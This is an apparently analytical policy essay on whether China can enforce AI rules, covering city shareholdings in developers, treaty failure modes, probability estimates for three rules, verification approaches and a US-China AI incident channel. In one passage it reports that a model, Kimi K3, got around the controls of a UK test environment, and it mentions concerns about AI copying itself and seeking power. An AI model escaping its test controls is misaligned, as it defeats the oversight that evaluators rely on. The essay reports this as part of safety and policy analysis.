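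Beijing has already made Chinese AI developers go without Nvidia chips that they badly want. Their own regulators forbid them to buy the chips, as Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, points out in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 interview. Six months later, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said there was a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state planning agency also blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, Hürriyet Daily News reports in *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

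The central government can control AI companies when it wants to, but chip purchases and takeovers are easier to police than safety testing. Each is a single transaction that officials can see and stop, and customs, which Beijing runs directly, can hold chips at the border. Restricting foreign chips also helps China's own chipmakers. Poor testing involves no transaction that officials would notice, and no domestic industry profits from stricter tests.

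### Cities that own shares in developers

Some local governments own shares in AI companies, which gives them more at stake than subsidies and prestige. In 2024 an investment company belonging to Beijing's Haidian district led a funding round for Zhipu, a model developer. In March 2025 Zhipu raised over 1 billion yuan in a round led by funds belonging to Hangzhou, and then 500 million yuan from a company owned by the city of Zhuhai. A Shanghai state investment company has backed StepFun, another model developer.

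A stake like this raises the cost of enforcement for a city. If a city has invested 1 billion yuan in a developer, and holding back a model cuts the developer's value by a tenth, the city loses 100 million yuan on paper. That is a thousand times the largest fine that most ministry rules allow. A city that subsidises a factory also loses if the factory closes, but it rarely stands to gain as much from a rise in the factory's share price.

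Not every city stake in a developer creates a conflict of interest for an inspector. Hangzhou and Zhuhai have invested in Zhipu, but their internet offices don't supervise it because it is based in Beijing. Haidian district's stake is more likely to create a conflict, since the district and Beijing's internet office both belong to the city government. An investor may also learn things about a company that a regulator doesn't know, and could pass them on to the regulator. There is no public case of a city shielding a developer because it held shares. A developer can also become a local champion without city capital, as DeepSeek did with money from its founder's hedge fund.

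### Where AI is harder than pollution

Central inspections worked, while they lasted, because Beijing and the cities had different priorities. Beijing wanted cleaner air more than a particular steelworks, the city wanted the steelworks, and a team from the capital could overrule the city. With frontier AI, much of the hesitation is in Beijing itself, because holding back a strong model would not only lose the city some prestige but also weaken China's position in its competition with the United States. An inspection team can't resolve a conflict between the central government's own aims. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University made the same point about the Chinese and US governments in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said both want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also stressed the value of AI for global competition, which makes it hard to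 take aggressive action together.

Frontier AI developers still run their own tests, so AI has had no equivalent of the 2013 reform that took air-quality monitoring out of cities' control.

Enforcement against a dangerous open-weight model has to work before the developer publishes the weights, a difficulty with no real equivalent in the older cases. Most of the successes in the earlier sections came from repetition, through daily readings, returning inspectors and weekly complaints. Suppose each inspection has a 60% chance of finding a violation. Inspectors who visit the same factory three times will find it 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³), and they can then stop the pollution. If they inspect an AI developer only once before a release, their chance of finding the violation in time is 60%.

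### How an AI treaty might fail in China

People who design AI treaties have to make the same inference from the older evidence, because a treaty restrains a Chinese developer only if Chinese officials enforce it. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit the development of superintelligence for 20 years. It relies on national regulators who are independent of politicians and can shut down a training run. In China such a treaty could fail in four ways:

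- The regulator answers to the Party and gives way when leaders or well-connected companies press it.
- A city helps its favourite developer prepare for inspections and filters what the regulator hears.
- A developer trains several models, each just below the permitted amount of computation, and combines them afterwards.
- The national leadership abandons the treaty once China can make enough advanced chips of its own.

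The older evidence supports the second danger well, since cities doctored their air readings for years. It gives less support to the first. Air data became more reliable when the central government, which is not independent of the Party, took control from city bureaus. This worked because the people collecting the readings no longer worked for the city leaders who were judged on them. Treaty negotiators could therefore ask for central control and competent staff, which China has provided before, rather than political independence, which it almost certainly won't provide. International inspectors already visit some Chinese civil nuclear sites and work with domestic bodies that are part of the government.

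The third danger is more speculative, because combining separately trained models into a much stronger one may not be easy. But any rule based on computation, including the draft export list with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, gives developers a reason to stay just under the limit. We can't learn much about the fourth danger from domestic enforcement, because it depends on what the leadership wants and what the United States does.

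### Whether AI will follow the internet

In the ChinaTalk interview, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has written on Chinese AI policy with Singer, bases a forecast on how China regulated the internet. He divides that history into three phases, which he calls control, harness and govern. The government first dealt with speech, for example by making people legally liable when others reposted their posts 500 times. It then encouraged internet businesses to spread through the economy. It turned to wider social effects only after that, with laws on cybersecurity and personal data and a campaign against monopolies.

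Sheehan thinks the control phase for AI ran from 2021 to 2023, the "AI+" plan belongs to the second phase, and the rules on companion apps mark the start of the third. Gewirtz expects a harsher version of this. He says officials left internet companies alone as long as they censored, then cracked down on the sector when they saw risks to the whole system. AI companies have "largely" faced censorship so far, and he doesn't see how they can avoid a similar crackdown.

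ChinaTalk's guests expect regulation to widen over time, whereas under Zhang's theory regulators swing between leniency and harshness. The companion rules and the growing campaigns fit the guests' view, and the mild treatment of ByteDance fits Zhang's. Both views rest largely on how China regulated the internet, and a single precedent can't show which parts of the pattern will repeat.

If AI regulation follows the same path as internet regulation, though, its expansion may not cover the most severe risks soon. The third phase has begun with addiction and the protection of minors, and Sheehan expects more attention to jobs and cybersecurity. These issues all produce complaints, victims or statistics, whereas a model's ability to help create a virus produces none of them until someone uses it.

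### Two views of Beijing's intentions

Experts disagree about whether China's leaders mean what they say about severe risks, but the evidence that they do has grown. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the concern from a 2024 framework, which warned that AI might one day copy itself and seek power, to a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, the two countries are beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety. Michael Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong told AFP that both sides understand the need for guardrails.

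Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is much more doubtful. He agrees that the risks will eventually require cooperation, but he calls China's willingness to make and keep robust international commitments on AI safety "low". Hürriyet Daily News, which carried both his view and Zeng's, also reported that little had followed from the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

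McGuire and the Straits Times disagree partly because they are discussing different things. McGuire means promises to other countries, which Beijing could refuse while imposing the same duties at home. The Straits Times' examples are mostly speeches, frameworks and the May 2026 opinions on AI agents, none of them binding. They are good evidence that leaders worry about losing control of AI, but the older record shows that Beijing can worry about a problem for years before it makes officials' careers depend on dealing with it. Some of the worry is also about foreign models. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models could endanger China's infrastructure, which gives China as much reason to catch up as to slow down.

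Sheehan's position falls between the two. He asked people involved in the 2025 framework what its new passages on safety meant. They said the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. He also reports that a technical standards group on AI safety and security started work in early 2026 under Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This seems the most useful of the three kinds of evidence, because it comes from the people who draft the texts, and because a concern could become a filing test through standards. But it predates the summer's incidents, and the leadership may have made up its mind since.

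Sheehan also thinks that Chinese developers are far behind American ones in testing for severe risks. He thinks this is because Chinese companies have so many compliance duties that they don't add voluntary tests, while American companies, which have few duties, put their effort into such tests. If he is right, this is the multitasking problem inside a company, and stricter enforcement of the content rules could make testing for dangerous capabilities worse. The staff who write 2,000 filing questions may be the same ones who would otherwise check whether a model can hack. But American developers have also had years of pressure from their own researchers, and frontier safety research is a newer field in China, as the Carnegie Endowment noted in July 2026, so lighter rules alone probably wouldn't lead to more testing.

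### A forecast for three rules

We can use the five enforcement steps to turn these arguments into numerical estimates of how likely officials are to make a company permanently change its conduct. The estimates are for a well-known Chinese company that, in 2027, publishes AI-generated content without labels, offers the public a chatbot that has no filing, or releases a frontier model without serious tests for dangerous capabilities.

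Each probability below assumes that the steps above it have succeeded. Warnings and rectification orders count as penalties. The figures are judgements, and a well-informed reader could easily disagree with most of them by 0.1 or 0.2.

| Step | Labelling | Filing | Dangerous-capability testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A binding rule covers the conduct | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Someone inspects | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
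| The inspection detects the violation | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| A penalty follows | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| The change lasts | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **All five** | **0.24** | **0.52** | **0.01** |

**Labelling.** The rules describe both kinds of label precisely, but providers may omit the visible one at a user's request, so the visible-label requirement doesn't cover every case (0.9). The CAC announced three rounds of penalties within eight months, so a well-known service can expect to be checked (0.8). Anyone can notice a missing visible label, but detecting a missing hidden one requires software (0.7). The CAC has penalised even ByteDance, though only with orders and warnings (0.8). The last step is the weakest, because many users would rather not have labels and nobody has published a repeat test of the services that broke the rules (0.6).

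Almost any chatbot for the general public needs a filing or registration (0.95). App stores check for it, which spares officials the work (0.9), and a missing filing number is easy to spot (0.9). Removing an unfiled app is routine, although a large company might get time to correct the problem (0.85). A company could relaunch the product under another name, but the stores would check it again (0.8).

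No measure now in force clearly requires tests for dangerous capabilities, so the 0.15 reflects the chance of a new rule in 2027 or a broad reading of an old one. With so few developers, officials could inspect most of them if they had a rule to apply, though they might lack the expertise (0.6). They would depend heavily on the developer's own results (0.4). Punishing a company at the front of a national race would be awkward, but defying a central rule would be risky for the company (0.5). The company would also have to test every later model properly, under constant pressure to release (0.5).

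The estimates are sensitive to the weakest step, whether penalties last. If labelling penalties lasted 90% of the time instead of 60%, the chance for labelling would rise from 24% to 36%. If they lasted 40% of the time, it would fall to 16%. For filing, varying the last step from 60% to 95% gives results between 39% and 62%.

For dangerous capabilities, the weakest step is the first, whether a binding rule clearly covers the tests. A new law that did so would raise the probability for that step from 0.15 to 0.9, but the chance that a violation is corrected would rise only from 1% to about 5%. If a central agency then ran the tests itself and detected 80% of violations instead of 40%, that chance would reach 11%. A new law would therefore achieve little on its own, which matches what happened when Beijing set pollution targets before it controlled the data.

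The results are less certain than their two-digit precision implies, because a mistake in one step probably comes with similar mistakes in the others. The correct result for labelling would be 12% if every figure used were 0.1 too high, and 45% if every figure were 0.1 too low. The order of the three rules is much more reliable than the numbers, since testing would match labelling only if the estimates for several steps were badly wrong at once.

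The chance that a firm complies is higher than any of these products, because firms often comply before any official turns up. They may want to sell abroad, fear a crackdown, expect the rule to tighten or agree with it. If 70% of firms would label their content anyway and officials correct 24% of the rest, compliance is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.24, or 77%. If 30% of frontier developers would test seriously anyway and officials correct 1% of the rest, compliance is 31%, and almost all of it is voluntary. Firms label voluntarily partly because they fear penalties, so the 70% would shrink if the CAC stopped enforcing the rule. The 30% depends little on that fear and far more on what developers believe about the danger.

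### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can check the labeling rule by looking for labels, and the filing rule by comparing the chatbots in an app store with the published filing numbers. To check the testing rule, they need either the developer's records or access to the model.

Testers who have a model can learn a good deal about it without the cooperation of Chinese inspectors. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. But this happened after the date Moonshot had planned to publish the model's weights.

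In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to check earlier and more reliably. The twelve authors work on both sides of the US-China divide and include Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong, Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They say aims must first be turned into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, an inspector could check the claim "We ran these 500 questions on this version of the model before releasing it" by comparing the logs, the questions and the released model, whereas "We test our models responsibly" is too vague to check.

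The paper discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight could mean inspectors reading a developer's logs on site. Proof could be a cryptographic record showing that a result came from a particular model, without revealing the model. Infrastructure could mean monitoring the chips and data centres on which developers train. The approaches differ in how much they rely on local officials. An inspector can be misled or bribed, as in Tianshui. A cryptographic record avoids that risk, although someone still has to make sure that the developer recorded the right model. Shih, Song and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing before the two countries could agree on them.

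Chips are the easiest of these to count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, with checks that include tracking AI chips. Outsiders could detect a large undeclared data centre without trusting anyone's paperwork, much as they could with satellite readings of sulphur dioxide. But the checks would verify a limit on training, which a developer could respect while skipping every safety test.

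China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has called for. But its standards let developers commission outside assessments, and they anticipate that outside researchers will test and audit open models. As with factories and their testing firms, outside assessments would help only if someone other than the developer picked the assessor.

### The incident channel with the United States

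China and the United States have also begun to talk directly about AI. Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). This is surprising given Sheehan's impression, just before the summit, that the American side was pushing the subject. On 20 September, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place during that round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

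After Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced another round of talks in November and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the agreement in two sentences and does not define what counts as an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups.

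Before the November talks, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a commentary titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said China and the United States still had to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what happens if a country doesn't report. The last item is notable coming from a Chinese state outlet because it concerns the consequences of breaking a promise, which developers' own commitments leave out.

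Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not make clear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

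The clearest public result on AI in November came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, after which Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement does not affect what a company must do before it releases a model. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

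An incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, so Gilad Abiri (2026) argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for Caixin, that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The Carnegie Endowment suggests a more modest start, with the two countries sharing some methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Sheehan thinks this is feasible at a fairly general level, but warns that knowing how to test for an ability can also help someone build it.

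Enforcement problems within China also affect the channel between Beijing and Washington. Beijing can warn Washington about a runaway model only if it knows about the model, and the first to know would be a developer with a product to protect and perhaps a city with a stake in the company. In 2008 Sanlu and Shijiazhuang were in that position and kept quiet, and Beijing found out through New Zealand. A working channel would give American companies and testing institutes a similar way to tell Beijing about a dangerous Chinese model without going through the developer's home city.
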